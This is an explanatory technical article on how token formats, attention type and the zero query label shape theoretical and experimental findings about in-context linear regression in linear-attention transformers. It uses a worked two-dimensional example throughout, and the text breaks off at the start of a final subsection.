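# How the token format shapes findings about in-context linear regression in linear-attention transformers

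## What is in-context linear regression, and how are its examples written as tokens?

In-context learning is the ability of a trained model to pick up a task from examples in its input without changing its weights. Given the text "maison → house, chat → cat, chien →", a language model will probably continue with "dog", although nothing in the prompt mentions translation. With ordinary text, it is hard to tell whether the model worked out the task from the two pairs or matched the prompt to a task that was common in its training data. Garg, Tsipras and colleagues (2022), in *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?*, avoided this problem by training models from scratch on mathematical functions that they generated themselves. Linear functions were their simplest case and have since become a standard way to study which algorithm a network runs on the examples in its prompt.

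### The task

In in-context linear regression, each prompt is built from a new random weight vector w, which is a list of d numbers. The inputs x_1, ..., x_n and x_query are also random lists of d numbers. Each input x_i has the label y_i = w·x_i, the sum of the products of matching entries. The prompt consists of the n labelled pairs followed by x_query, and the model has to output w·x_query. The model isn't given w, and w changes with every prompt, so the model can't rely on a single stored linear function and has to use the pairs to make its prediction.

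In-context linear regression involves two kinds of learning. During training, an optimiser adjusts the transformer's weights to reduce the squared difference between the prediction and the true label over many random prompts. The weights are then frozen, and in-context learning is whatever the network does with the pairs in a new prompt. The research question concerns this second process.

Garg and colleagues drew w and all the inputs from a standard normal distribution with d = 20. They trained for 500,000 steps with 64 prompts per step, which comes to 32 million different weight vectors. They calculated that if the model had simply stored those vectors, even the best of them would leave an average error of about 0.2 on a new prompt. The trained model's error was below 0.001 when it had 40 examples, so the network computes something from the pairs, though it is harder to determine what.

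A tiny case will serve as the running example. It has two dimensions and two examples:

- x_1 = (1, 0) with label y_1 = 2
- x_2 = (1, 1) with label y_2 = 1
- x_query = (0, 1), label unknown

The true weights are (2, −1). The first example fixes the first weight at 2, and the second example then requires 2 + w_2 = 1. The correct answer for the query is −1.

### Three candidate algorithms

Most of the debate concerns three textbook ways of getting from the pairs to a prediction.

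**One-step gradient descent** starts with all weights at zero and improves them once. The quantity to reduce is the squared error on the examples, L(w) = (1/2n) Σ (w·x_i − y_i)². A gradient step moves w in the direction in which L falls fastest, by an amount that depends on a step size η. From zero weights, that gives

```
w_GD       = (η/n) Σ y_i x_i
prediction = (η/n) Σ y_i (x_i · x_query)
```

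Each label is thus weighted in proportion to the dot product between its input and the query. In the running example, w_GD is (η/2)·(3, 1) and the prediction is η/2. This is positive for every positive step size, so one gradient step always gets the sign wrong. The error arises because both inputs have a 1 in their first coordinate, and the step does not correct for this overlap. With many standard normal inputs, the overlaps average out, and for η = 1 the estimate approaches the true w. Garg and colleagues used this predictor with η = 1 as one of their baselines, describing it as an average of the values y_i x_i.

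**Least squares** goes all the way to the weights with the smallest total squared error. Write the inputs as the rows of a matrix X and the labels as a column y. Then

```
w_LS = (XᵀX)⁻¹ Xᵀy
```

In the running example, Xᵀy is (3, 1), the same vector as in the gradient step. Multiplying it by the inverse matrix corrects for overlap and gives (2, −1), so least squares predicts −1, the correct value. With fewer examples than dimensions, the inverse does not exist because many weight vectors fit the examples perfectly. The usual convention is to take the shortest one.

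**Ridge regression** adds a penalty λ‖w‖² on large weights to the sum of squared errors, which changes the formula only slightly:

```
w_ridge = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹ Xᵀy
```

Here I is the identity matrix. The penalty helps when the labels contain noise. For λ = 1, the running example gives the weights (1, 0) and the prediction 0. Ridge regression also connects the other two algorithms. It becomes least squares as λ shrinks to zero. When λ is very large, the term XᵀX is negligible and the weights are approximately Xᵀy/λ, which is the result of a single gradient step with a small step size.

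So one prompt can be enough to tell the candidate algorithms apart, and researchers compare each one's predictions with the transformer's. For example, *What Learning Algorithm Is In-Context Learning?* (Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues, 2022) measured the squared difference between a transformer's predictions and those of each textbook algorithm, averaged over random prompts. A large difference rules out an algorithm as a description of the transformer's predictions, but a small one does not prove that the transformer follows the same steps internally.

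### What a transformer does to its tokens

*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer, a type of neural network, for machine translation. A transformer reads a sequence of equal-length vectors, called tokens, and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer updates every token but keeps the number of tokens the same. A standard layer has an attention step, which mixes information between tokens, and a small feed-forward network, which works on each token separately. Both have a residual connection, which means they add their result to the token instead of overwriting it.

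Attention is the only part of a transformer that moves information between tokens, so if an input and its label are in different tokens, the model can combine them only in an attention step.

That step works as follows. The layer multiplies each token e_i by three learned matrices to obtain a key k_i, a query q_i and a value v_i. (This "query" is a piece of the machinery, present for every token, and has nothing to do with x_query.) Softmax attention, the standard kind, then updates token j by

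```
e_j ← e_j + P Σ_i a_ij v_i

a_ij = exp(k_i·q_j / √m) / Σ_l exp(k_l·q_j / √m)
```

where m is the length of the keys and P is one more learned matrix. The scores a_ij are positive and add up to one, so the token receives a weighted average of the values, with most of the weight on tokens whose keys match its query. Real models run several such operations, called heads, side by side.

Linear attention drops the exponential and the division:

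```
e_j ← e_j + (1/n) P Σ_i (k_i·q_j) v_i
```

The name comes from Katharopoulos, Vyas and colleagues (2020), in *Transformers are RNNs*, who wanted a transformer whose computation grows in proportion to the length of the sequence rather than its square. Unlike the version above, theirs passes keys and queries through a function that keeps the scores positive, then divides by the sum of the scores. The regression studies mostly leave out both steps. In *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2023) describe the missing softmax as their only departure from the standard attention layer.

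Without the softmax, attention scores can be negative and of any size, and the whole update consists of sums of products of token entries. This makes the model simple enough to analyze mathematically. In *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning*, Bai and Huang (2026) derive an exact formula for how the weights of a single linear-attention layer change during training, which nobody can do for a full-size transformer. Removing the softmax also allows one such layer to carry out a gradient step if the data are in a suitable form.

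### Three ways to write the prompt

A transformer needs vectors of equal length, but an input has d entries and a label is a single number, so researchers must choose how to write them as tokens. *Asymptotic theory of in-context learning by linear attention* (2024) notes that the mapping from sequences to matrices "is not unique" and follows the convention of earlier work. In the layouts below, every column is one token.

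The **stacked format** puts each input on top of its label:

```
x_1   x_2   ...   x_n   x_query
y_1   y_2   ...   y_n   0
```

The last token has no label to hold, so its label slot contains a zero, and the model's prediction appears in that slot after the final layer. In this format the running example needs three tokens:

```
first coordinate     1   1   0
second coordinate    0   1   1
label                2   1   0
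```

von Oswald and colleagues popularised this layout. They also pointed out that it differs from the way most related work, and language modelling in particular, builds tokens, and they ran a further experiment with alternating tokens for that reason. The theoretical literature has largely stayed with stacking. Bai and Huang use it, and *Transformers are almost optimal metalearners for linear classification* (2025) carries the same matrix over to a task in which the labels are classes.

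The **interleaved format** gives inputs and labels a token each and fills the unused slots with zeros:

```
x_1   0     x_2   0     ...   x_n   0     x_query
0     y_1   0     y_2   ...   0     y_n   0
```

The running example now takes five tokens:

```
first coordinate     1   0   1   0   0
second coordinate    0   0   1   0   1
label                0   2   0   1   0
```

Separate tokens go back to Garg and colleagues and Akyürek and colleagues, who padded them differently. Akyürek and colleagues used vectors of length d + 1 with a slot reserved for the label, as above. Garg and colleagues added zeros to the label only until it was as long as an input, so the label and the first input coordinate share a slot. In the running example, y_2 = 1 would become (1, 0), which is identical to x_1, so only its place in the sequence shows that it is a label. *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order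 Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression* (2023) uses the same padding and model.

The argument for the interleaved format, which gives inputs and outputs separate tokens, is that it resembles ordinary text. Xing, Xu and colleagues (2024) observe in *Theoretical Understanding of In-Context Learning in Shallow Transformers with Unstructured Data* that each word in a sentence has its own token, whatever its logical relation to the others, and the model has to discover which words belong together. They argue that stacking each input and its output in one token makes learning easier because the pairs are already matched, but that prompts don't come in this form.

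The **arrow format** goes one step further towards text. Dong, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, put a blank token between each input and its label, in the place of the "→" in "chat → cat":

```
x_1   0   0     ...   x_n   0   0     x_query   0   0
0     0   y_1   ...   0     0   y_n   0         0   0
```

The prompt ends with a blank arrow and another blank token, and the answer appears in the last of these. They add a blank answer token to their interleaved prompts too, whereas most others read the prediction from the token that holds x_query. (Their labels are vectors of length d, so their tokens have 2d entries. Nothing in the layout depends on this.)

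The names of these formats vary across the literature, which makes papers harder to compare. Anwar, von Oswald and colleagues (2024) use both of the older formats in *Understanding In-Context Learning of Linear Models in Transformers Through an Adversarial Lens*, but give them their own names.

| Format | Anwar and colleagues | Xing and colleagues | Dong and colleagues | Tokens for n examples and a query |
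|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stacked | Concat | structured | single-token | n + 1 |
| Interleaved | Interleave | unstructured | pairwise | 2n + 1, or 2n + 2 with an answer token |
| Arrow | – | – | triplet | 3n + 3 |

### Position codes and causal masks

Attention as defined above ignores the order of the tokens because its update is a sum over all of them. This is harmless for stacked tokens, since the order of the examples doesn't affect a regression.

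A transformer with no information about token order cannot solve the regression task from interleaved tokens. Swapping the two labels in the running example pairs (1, 0) with 1 and (1, 1) with 2. The weights that fit are now (1, 1), and the right answer for the query changes from −1 to +1. The swap changes the tokens themselves in the stacked format, but in the interleaved format it only reorders the same five tokens. Without order information, the transformer must therefore return the same prediction for both problems, however many layers it has.

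The usual remedy is a position code, a vector that marks a token's place in the sequence. Vaswani and colleagues add a pattern of sines and cosines to each token. Dong and colleagues instead append a list of zeros with a single 1 at the token's position, which leaves the data entries unchanged and keeps the algebra manageable.

A causal mask restricts each token to itself and the tokens before it, so in the formulas above, the sum for token j runs only over i ≤ j. The mask also provides some information about order, since the first token draws on one token and the fifth on five. But its main purpose is to prevent the model from using later tokens that contain the answers during training. Language models learn by predicting every next token in a text, and Garg and colleagues similarly trained with an every-position loss, in which the model predicts a label at each input from the pairs before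 it. Xing and colleagues report that without a mask, when the tokens carry position codes, the model copies the labels from later tokens. It reaches a training loss of almost zero but is useless on a prompt that ends with an unanswered query.

The stacked format does not allow this kind of training without some change, because the token for x_i already contains y_i. Studies that stack their tokens therefore normally use a final-query loss, which scores only the prediction for x_query. The choice of loss can affect what a study can detect. *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (2025), which uses separate tokens, calls the every-position loss an important design choice because many regression algorithms make the same prediction once the context is long enough. They differ at the early positions, where there are few examples.

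Token format, architecture and loss can be chosen separately, but studies tend to vary them together. In a typical example, Anwar and colleagues use stacked prompts with a single layer of linear attention and a loss on the final query, and interleaved prompts with a small GPT-2 style model that has softmax attention, a causal mask and a loss at every position. When a study of the first kind reports gradient descent and one of the second kind reports least squares, the difference could come from the token format, but also from the architecture or the loss.

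## Why can one linear-attention layer do a gradient step when input and label share a token?

A gradient step from zero weights needs only the sum of the products y_i x_i from the examples. A linear-attention layer multiplies the entries of each context token with one another and adds up the results over all tokens. If each token holds both x_i and y_i, the results include the sum of the products y_i x_i, and the layer only has to select it and multiply it by x_query.

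### The sum inside the layer

The keys, queries and values of linear attention are k_i = W_K e_i, q_j = W_Q e_j and v_i = W_V e_i. Substituting these into the update for token e_j and moving the fixed matrices out of the sum gives

```
change in e_j = (1/n) P W_V G W_Kᵀ W_Q e_j

G = Σ_i e_i e_iᵀ
```

The term e_i e_iᵀ is a table with the product of every pair of entries in token i. Everything that the layer takes from the examples passes through G. Mahankali, Hashimoto and Ma (2023), in *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner*, write this matrix in blocks for stacked tokens:

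```
G = [ Σ x_i x_iᵀ    Σ y_i x_i ]
    [ Σ y_i x_iᵀ    Σ y_i²    ]
```

In the running example, the two labelled tokens are (1, 0, 2) and (1, 1, 1), so

```
    [ 1 0 2 ]   [ 1 1 1 ]   [ 2 1 3 ]
G = [ 0 0 0 ] + [ 1 1 1 ] = [ 1 1 1 ]
    [ 2 0 4 ]   [ 1 1 1 ]   [ 3 1 5 ]
```

The bottom row begins with (3, 1), which is 2·(1, 0) + 1·(1, 1), the sum of the y_i x_i.

This block is the gradient at zero weights, apart from its sign and a factor of 1/n. The squared error L(w) has the gradient (1/n) Σ (w·x_i − y_i) x_i, and at w = 0 the term w·x_i vanishes, which leaves −(1/n) Σ y_i x_i. (Adding the query token to the sum makes no difference to this block, because its label slot holds a zero.)

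### The weights of Proposition 1

von Oswald and colleagues give explicit weights for this step in their Proposition 1. With one number per label and zero starting weights, the matrices are

```
W_K = W_Q = [ I  0 ]     W_V = [ 0   0 ]     P = η I
            [ 0  0 ]           [ 0  −1 ]
```

where the I in W_K and W_Q is the d × d identity matrix. (They write the factor 1/n into P. For starting weights w_0 other than zero, the lower left block of W_V contains w_0, and the value becomes the prediction error w_0·x_i − y_i.)

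W_K and W_Q erase the label slot, so the attention score between tokens i and j is the dot product x_i·x_j. W_V erases the input and reverses the sign of the label, so the value is (0, −y_i). The inputs stay as they are and each label slot changes as follows:

```
y_j ← y_j − (η/n) Σ_i y_i (x_i·x_j)
```

The query's label slot starts at zero and ends at minus the one-step prediction, so a final multiplication by −1 gives the answer. In the running example, the dot products with x_query = (0, 1) are 0 for the first input and 1 for the second. The prediction is

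```
(η/2)(2·0 + 1·1) = η/2
```

The layer thus reproduces the gradient-step value exactly, including its wrong sign (the correct answer is −1).

The minus sign in W_V turns the labels in the other tokens into residuals, the parts of the labels that the new weight vector (η/2)(3, 1) does not account for. The first label changes from 2 to 2 − 3η/2 and the second from 1 to 1 − 2η. The layer changes the data instead of writing out a weight vector, and the remaining regression problem is the one gradient descent would face after its step. Another layer can then continue from there.

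Many other weights give the same result. Only the products P W_V and W_Kᵀ W_Q matter, and one can grow by any factor if the other shrinks by the same factor. Zhang, Frei and Bartlett (2023), in *Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context*, point out that even within these products, only the last row of P W_V and the first d columns of W_Kᵀ W_Q affect the prediction. *Learning Linear Regression with Low-Rank Tasks in-Context* (2025) makes some further simplifying assumptions and reduces the layer to a single d × d matrix A:

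```
prediction = x_queryᵀ A · (1/n) Σ y_i x_i
```

In this reduced model, training can change only A. If A = ηI, the layer takes a plain gradient step. With any other matrix, it does **preconditioned gradient descent**, which multiplies the gradient by a fixed matrix before taking the step.

### Why one plain step fails for correlated inputs

Since y_i = w·x_i, the sum in the gradient step is itself a matrix times the true weights:

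```
(1/n) Σ y_i x_i = S w,    S = (1/n) Σ x_i x_iᵀ
```

So one step with η = 1 returns S w, while the correct answer is w. The two agree only if S is close to the identity matrix. In the running example, 2S has the rows (2, 1) and (1, 1), and multiplying it by w = (2, −1) gives (3, 1). The second entry should be negative, but it is positive because the overlap between the coordinates adds 2 from the first weight to the −1 from the second.

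With independent standard normal coordinates, such overlaps average out in long prompts. If the coordinates are correlated in the input distribution, the overlaps remain however many examples the prompt contains. Zhang and colleagues show that for inputs with covariance matrix Λ, the step approaches Λw rather than w as the prompt grows. For example, suppose two coordinates have variance 1 and correlation 0.5, with the same true weights (2, −1). One step with η = 1 then converges to (1.5, 0), so the second coordinate appears to have no effect.

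A preconditioner corrects this. Multiplying (1.5, 0) by Λ⁻¹ gives back (2, −1). A single layer can apply a preconditioner because A can be any matrix. However, A is part of the trained weights, so it reflects the inputs typical of training. Least squares instead computes (XᵀX)⁻¹ from the inputs in the prompt, which one linear-attention layer cannot do.

### What a trained layer does

Proposition 1 only shows that suitable weights exist. To test whether training produces them, von Oswald and colleagues trained a single linear-attention layer on prompts with 10 examples in 10 dimensions. They drew each input coordinate independently and uniformly between −1 and 1, drew the true regression weights from a standard normal distribution and added no noise. Every training step used 2,048 new prompts, and the loss included only the prediction for the query. For comparison, they took one step of gradient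 descent with the step size that worked best over 10,000 training prompts.

On 10,000 validation prompts, the trained layer and the gradient step had the same loss, nearly identical predictions, and nearly identical sensitivity of those predictions to x_query. Since the layer's prediction is linear in x_query, this sensitivity is the weight vector that the layer in effect applies to the query. The comparison therefore covers the whole fitted linear model and doesn't depend on which query a prompt contains.

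Two different procedures can still give the same predictions on typical data, so they ran further tests:

- **Weight interpolation.** They corrected the trained weights for the arbitrary scaling factor and averaged them with the weights from Proposition 1. The averaged layer had the same loss as the two originals. The similarity is visible in the matrices themselves, which have the block pattern of the construction after rescaling.
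- **Shifted data.** They made the inputs or the true weights larger or smaller than in training, and also drew inputs from normal, exponential and Laplace distributions. The layer and the gradient step continued to match. For inputs well outside the training range, both got much worse, because the step size was then too large.
- **Repeated application.** They applied the trained layer many times in a row, although it had only learned to do one step. Both procedures diverged quickly. When the researchers scaled each update by 0.75, both reduced the loss steadily over 50 steps.

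The interpolation test is the most convincing because it compares the weights directly. Matching errors on shifted data are also informative, since a layer that had learned a better method would probably not fail where gradient descent does. With some random seeds, though, the loss hardly moved for a long time before dropping suddenly, and adding a second attention head fixed this. A layer trained on a small fixed set of prompts, such as 128, did not match gradient descent.

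Matching one step of gradient descent also falls far short of solving the task. Ten noiseless examples determine ten weights exactly, so least squares would have practically zero error. For standard normal inputs, one gradient step with the best step size still leaves a fraction (d + 1)/(n + d + 1) of the error that a model would make by always predicting zero. With n = d = 10, that is 11/21, or about half, and the uniform inputs in this experiment give nearly the same figure.

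### Three proofs that the gradient step is optimal

In 2023, three groups independently proved that a gradient step is the best that such a layer can do, or that training leads to it. They used almost the same model: stacked tokens, a zero-label query, one head of linear attention, a final-query loss and an unlimited supply of random prompts. Their assumptions about the data and their conclusions differ. One of the three papers is *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning* (Ahn, Cheng and colleagues, 2023). In the table, N(0, Σ) is a normal distribution with mean zero and covariance matrix Σ.

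| Theorem | Inputs | True weights | Label noise | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ahn and colleagues | N(0, Σ) | N(0, I) | none | One preconditioned gradient step reaches the lowest possible loss |
| Zhang and colleagues | N(0, Λ) | N(0, I) | none | Training from suitable starting weights converges to such a step |
| Mahankali and colleagues, main result | N(0, I) | N(0, I) | normal | All weights with the lowest loss give one plain gradient step |
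| Mahankali and colleagues, correlated inputs | N(0, Σ) | N(0, Σ⁻¹) | normal | The same, with Σ⁻¹ as the preconditioner |

Mahankali and colleagues also explain why the layer learns gradient descent when a better method exists. They rewrite the loss as a constant plus the average squared distance between the layer's effective weight vector and the ridge regression solution. Training therefore pushes the layer towards ridge regression, the best possible predictor for noisy labels. But ridge regression needs a matrix inverse, and the layer's effective weights are at most quadratic in the inputs. The layer therefore learns the closest predictor it can represent, which is one step of gradient descent.

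Two symmetries identify that predictor. Reversing the sign of w reverses every label and the correct answer, and both versions of the prompt are equally likely. The blocks Σ x_i x_iᵀ and Σ y_i² of the matrix G don't change under this reversal, so on their own they can only add error to the prediction, which leaves Σ y_i x_i. Rotating the inputs also doesn't change the distribution, so the best A treats every direction the same and is a multiple of the identity. The same reasoning covers some nonlinear tasks. For instance, if the labels come from a randomly drawn neural network, the best layer still does one gradient step for *linear* regression, possibly with a different step size.

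Of the three groups, only Zhang and colleagues prove a result about the course of training. They show that gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps, converges to the optimum even though the loss surface is not convex. Their proof requires small starting weights of a special form, in which P W_V uses only the label slot and W_Kᵀ W_Q uses only the input slot, so the solution's pattern of zeros is present from the start. They leave other starting weights to future work. Von Oswald and colleagues partly address those cases with experiments that started from ordinary small random weights and arrived at the same pattern.

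For correlated inputs and weights drawn from N(0, I), the optimal layer has an explicit formula, which Ahn and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues found separately:

```
prediction = x_queryᵀ Γ⁻¹ · (1/M) Σ y_i x_i

Γ = (1 + 1/n) Λ + (1/n) tr(Λ) I
```

Here n is the number of examples in the training prompts, M is the number in the new prompt, and tr(Λ) is the sum of the input variances. For large n, Γ is close to Λ, so the preconditioner approximately corrects for the input covariance. For small n, the extra terms shrink the prediction, much as the penalty does in ridge regression.

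This formula makes it easy to tell the layer from least squares. The shrinkage depends on the length of the *training* prompts and stays the same when a new prompt is longer. For example, Anwar and colleagues use d = 20 and n = 40. With uncorrelated inputs of variance 1, Γ is then 1.525 times the identity, so even with a million examples the layer would predict only about 66% of the correct value. Without noise, least squares is exact from the twentieth example onwards.

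A change in the distribution of the inputs causes a larger error. If all inputs in a prompt, including the query, are twice as large as in training, the layer's prediction is eight times as large, while the correct answer doubles. Zhang and colleagues find that the layer still predicts well when the rule for the labels changes, or when the query is unusual and the prompt is long, but not when the distribution of the example inputs changes. Training on prompts with many different covariance matrices doesn't solve this, since one fixed matrix can't be the inverse of all of them.

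All three theorems leave out the softmax, though Ahn and colleagues obtain an optimum of the same form for attention with ReLU, a function that sets negative scores to zero. In the experiments of von Oswald and colleagues, a single softmax head could not match a gradient step with 10 examples. Two heads came much closer, because the difference between them cancels most of the distortion from the softmax. Later theory suggests that this distortion fades in long prompts. *Self-Attention as a Covariance Readout* (2026) proves that, in the long-prompt limit, the output of one softmax head points in the direction of a gradient step, provided that keys and queries use the input slot and values use the label slot. *Softmax as Linear Attention in the Large-Prompt Regime* (2025) extends the convergence result of Zhang and colleagues to softmax attention in the same limit. Both papers keep the stacked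 format with its zero-label query.

### More layers and GD++

After one layer, each token contains its input and a residual. The next layer forms the same kind of sum with residuals in place of labels, and this sum is again the gradient at the current weights. A stack of K layers can therefore do K gradient steps. In the running example with η = 1, the prediction is 0.5 after one layer, 0 after two and −0.125 after three, moving slowly toward −1.

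Progress is slow because of the eigenvalues of the matrix XᵀX = Σ x_i x_iᵀ, which are the factors by which it stretches its two main directions. In the running example, they are 2.62 and 0.38. The larger one limits the step size, since bigger steps would overshoot in that direction. With such small steps, the error in the other direction shrinks by only about 19% per step.

When von Oswald and colleagues trained models with several layers, these did better than the same number of plain gradient steps. The models had found a use for the block Σ x_i x_iᵀ in the upper left of G, which Proposition 1 ignores. Each layer also changes the inputs:

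```
x_j ← x_j − γ Σ_i x_i (x_i·x_j)
```

The researchers called gradient descent with this extra operation **GD++**. It shrinks the inputs most in the directions where they are largest, turning an eigenvalue λ of XᵀX into λ(1 − γλ)². In the running example with γ = 0.2, the inputs become (0.6, −0.2) and (0.4, 0.6), and their dot product falls from 1 to 0.12. The eigenvalues are now 0.59 and 0.33, which allows much larger steps. If the second layer uses a step size of 4, the prediction moves from 0.5 to −0.58, compared with 0 for two plain steps of size 1. The regression problem remains valid because the query goes through the same transformation as the examples.

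GD++ needed only one additional parameter, γ, to match the predictions and loss of a trained model that applied one layer twice. Averaging that model's weights with a GD++ construction worked as it had for one layer. To match a model with five separate layers, GD++ needed a separate η and γ for each layer. The five-layer model's loss was close to zero and its predictions matched GD++ almost perfectly, but averaging the weights increased the loss, so the evidence that the model and GD++ share a mechanism is weaker here.

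The theory is also weaker. Ahn and colleagues prove that, for uncorrelated inputs, there are weights of the GD++ form at which the gradient of the training loss is zero or arbitrarily close to it. For correlated inputs, the matching solution adds the preconditioner Σ⁻¹. Such a point may not be the best one, and they show that the loss can have several such points. They also fix some of the weights at zero so that the attention scores depend only on the inputs. Within these limits, they trained three-layer models on 10 examples in 5 dimensions, and the weights approached the predicted form as the loss approached zero.

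The best solution can be quite different if all layers must share their weights. *Context Collapse* (Ott, 2025) analysed two such layers with two-dimensional inputs, again as preconditioned gradient descent. The optimal preconditioner only rescales the gradient when there are fewer than 15 examples, but also rotates it when there are 15 or more.

### What the stacked format contributes

All these results depend on the block Σ y_i x_i, which exists because the researchers wrote x_i and y_i into the same vector. The layer multiplies the entries of each token with one another, and any two entries of a token belong to the same example, so no separate step is needed to match labels to inputs. Inputs and labels also occupy fixed slots, so a constant matrix can separate them.

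The format also lets the layer work without a position code, because G is the same for any order of the examples. However, swapping only the two labels in the running example changes the sum from (3, 1) to (3, 2).

The researchers knew how much the token format matters. Mahankali and colleagues explain in a footnote that with separate tokens they would also have to deal with attention scores between labels and inputs of different examples, and that stacking "simplifies the analysis". Zhang and colleagues describe the layout as the user's choice and warn that in-context learning will develop differently under other layouts. Their theorems therefore don't cover a layer that first has to match the labels to their inputs.

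## What does the zero in the query's label slot do?

The zero in the query token (x_query, 0) reserves space for the prediction, sets the starting guess, keeps the query out of some of the layer's sums, and marks the label as missing. The slot also affects which losses researchers can train on.

### A slot for the prediction and a starting guess

An attention layer adds its result to the token, so the label slot needs a starting value. If that value is zero, the slot contains only the layer's update afterwards. In the running example with η = 1, the layer of Proposition 1 turns (0, 1, 0) into (0, 1, −0.5), so the slot then contains the negative of the one-step prediction.

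The starting value also corresponds to something in gradient descent. A step from any starting weights w_0 gives

```
prediction = w_0·x_query + (η/n) Σ (y_i − w_0·x_i)(x_i·x_query)
```

The layer computes the sum, but the query's label slot must already contain the term w_0·x_query. Zero is the correct value when w_0 = 0, since zero weights predict zero for every input.

For nonzero starting weights w_0, von Oswald and colleagues suggest the query token (x_query, −w_0·x_query). The minus sign is there because their layer subtracts the change in the prediction from every label slot. This changes the query's slot from minus the old prediction to minus the new one, and multiplying by −1 at the end gives the prediction itself.

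Suppose the running example starts from w_0 = (2, −0.5), which is close to the true weights (2, −1). The initial guess for the query is −0.5, so the slot starts at its negative, 0.5. With η = 1 and a sum over the two labelled examples only, the layer adds 0.25, bringing the slot to 0.75. Flipping the sign gives a prediction of −0.75, and the correct answer is −1. If the slot had started at zero, the output would have been −0.25, which is the correction without the initial guess.

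### Replacing the zero with a learned guess

Zero is a sensible starting value if the true weights are centred on zero, as in most of these studies. *The Initialization Determines Whether In-Context Learning Is Gradient Descent* (Xie, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) instead drew the weights from a normal distribution with a nonzero mean, w_*. It used 10 dimensions and 10 noiseless examples, and compared linear attention with one gradient descent step from w_*.

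With the zero left in place, the trained layer matched the gradient step only when w_* = 0. Otherwise, the gap between them grew in proportion to ‖w_*‖². Adding attention heads reduced the loss up to d + 1 = 11 heads but didn't close the gap. Xie and colleagues also prove that increasing the number of heads from d + 1 to d + 2 cannot lower the best achievable loss.

A short calculation for plain gradient descent gives the same pattern. With standard normal inputs and the best step size, the expected squared errors are

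```
start at w_*:   d · (d + 1)/(n + d + 1)
start at zero:  (d + ‖w_*‖²) · (d + 1)/(n + d + 1)
```

With n = d = 10, the difference is about half of ‖w_*‖². The layer can't simply add the missing guess w_*·x_query, because it always multiplies the query by sums over the context, and these vary from prompt to prompt. (An extra entry fixed at 1 in every token would remove this obstacle, since the sum of 1·1 over the examples is always n. A second head could then add the guess.)

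Xie and colleagues fill the slot with w·x_query, where w is a vector learned along with the model's other weights. A single head then matched the gradient step for every prior mean they tried. When they instead set w_* = 0 and put a deliberately wrong guess in the slot, the gap returned in proportion to the square of the error. Their layer has the opposite sign from von Oswald and colleagues' construction, so the prediction needs no sign flip. But this also means that the context labels no longer turn into residuals, so a second layer could not continue the descent.

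In one theorem, they claim that with unlimited examples and w_* ≠ 0, there are no weights at which the gradient of the training loss is zero. This is hard to accept as stated, because with unlimited standard normal inputs, one step from zero with η = 1 recovers the true weights exactly. The loss is then zero, its lowest possible value, so its gradient must be zero too. In the formulas above, the gap also shrinks as n grows. The experiments are sound evidence of a limitation for short prompts, but not of one that remains however many examples are added.

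Xie and colleagues also had the language models Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B rate how similar two sentences were. Giving the models initial guesses reduced their error. But the guesses came from another model, so they added information to the prompt, which could explain the improvement without any gradient descent.

Other work puts the starting point elsewhere. *On the Robustness of Transformers against Context Hijacking for Linear Classification* (2025) proves that a multi-layer transformer can take several preconditioned gradient steps from any starting weights. In *Theoretical Perspectives on Data Quality and Synergistic Effects* (2026), the token has separate slots for a weight vector, which starts at zero. The layer produces the next weight vector, the model appends it to the prompt as a new token, and the process repeats.

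### When the query enters the attention sum

Full self-attention sums over all tokens, including the query. Gradient descent should use only the labelled examples, so either the query's contribution has to be zero or a mask has to remove it.

*Understanding Generalization and Forgetting in In-Context Continual Learning* (2026) writes the prediction of an unmasked layer as a product of three factors, which makes the extra term easy to find. Let (a, b) be the last row of P W_V, where a has one entry for each input coordinate and b belongs to the label slot. Let B be the upper d × d block of W_KᵀW_Q and cᵀ the first d entries of its last row. With e_q = (x_query, 0) and G as the sum over the labelled examples,

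```
prediction = (1/n) [aᵀ  b] (G + e_q e_qᵀ) [ B  ] x_query

[ cᵀ ]

e_q e_qᵀ   = [ x_query x_queryᵀ   0 ]
             [ 0                  0 ]

extra term = (1/n) (a·x_query)(x_queryᵀ B x_query)
```

The zero label removes b and c from the extra term but leaves a. If a = 0, the term is zero for every query. In Proposition 1, a is ηw_0 and B is the identity, so the term is (η/n)(w_0·x_query)‖x_query‖², which is zero when w_0 = 0. Von Oswald and colleagues therefore exclude the query in their theory but do not mask it in practice, because they found that training from small attention weights keeps w_0 close to zero.

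In that construction, the query's value is w_0·x_query minus the contents of its label slot. The value is zero if the slot contains the current guess, because the query then looks like an example that the model already fits perfectly. If the weights are zero, that guess is also zero. If the slot starts at the alternative, −w_0·x_query, the value is 2w_0·x_query, so the mask is necessary.

The protection lasts for only one layer. After a step Δw, the query's slot contains 0 − Δw·x_query, which is the residual of an example with label zero. Without a mask, the second layer therefore uses the query as an example with a false label, and the stack performs gradient descent on n + 1 examples. In the running example with η = 1, the second layer then predicts −0.25 instead of 0. This is closer to −1, the value the masked version approaches with more layers, but the unmasked prediction settles at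 −1/3, the least-squares answer for the three points. If there are more dimensions than examples, the unmasked stack generally ends up predicting zero for every query, since it can fit the false label exactly.

Trained weights don't have to follow this construction, but many studies avoid the problem with a mask, usually a diagonal matrix with a 1 for each example and a 0 for the query. The mask prevents every token from attending to the query while still letting the query attend to the examples.

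Sums of inputs alone need the mask even in the first layer, since a zero label can't remove x_query from them. Hagiwara (2026), in *In-context learning of solution to simple linear regression task using transformer*, works with one-dimensional inputs and a regression line that has an intercept. The tokens are (1, x_i, y_i), and the query is (1, u, 0). The least-squares prediction is

```
ȳ + (C/V)(u − x̄)
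```

where x̄ and ȳ are the averages of the inputs and labels, V is the variance of the inputs and C is their covariance with the labels. The first layer computes the averages. If the inputs are 1, 2 and 3 and the query is 10, a plain average over all four tokens gives x̄ = 4 instead of 2. An earlier version of the construction had no mask and had to assume a prompt so long that one extra token made little difference. With the mask, Hagiwara no longer needs that assumption.

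### Zero as a missing label

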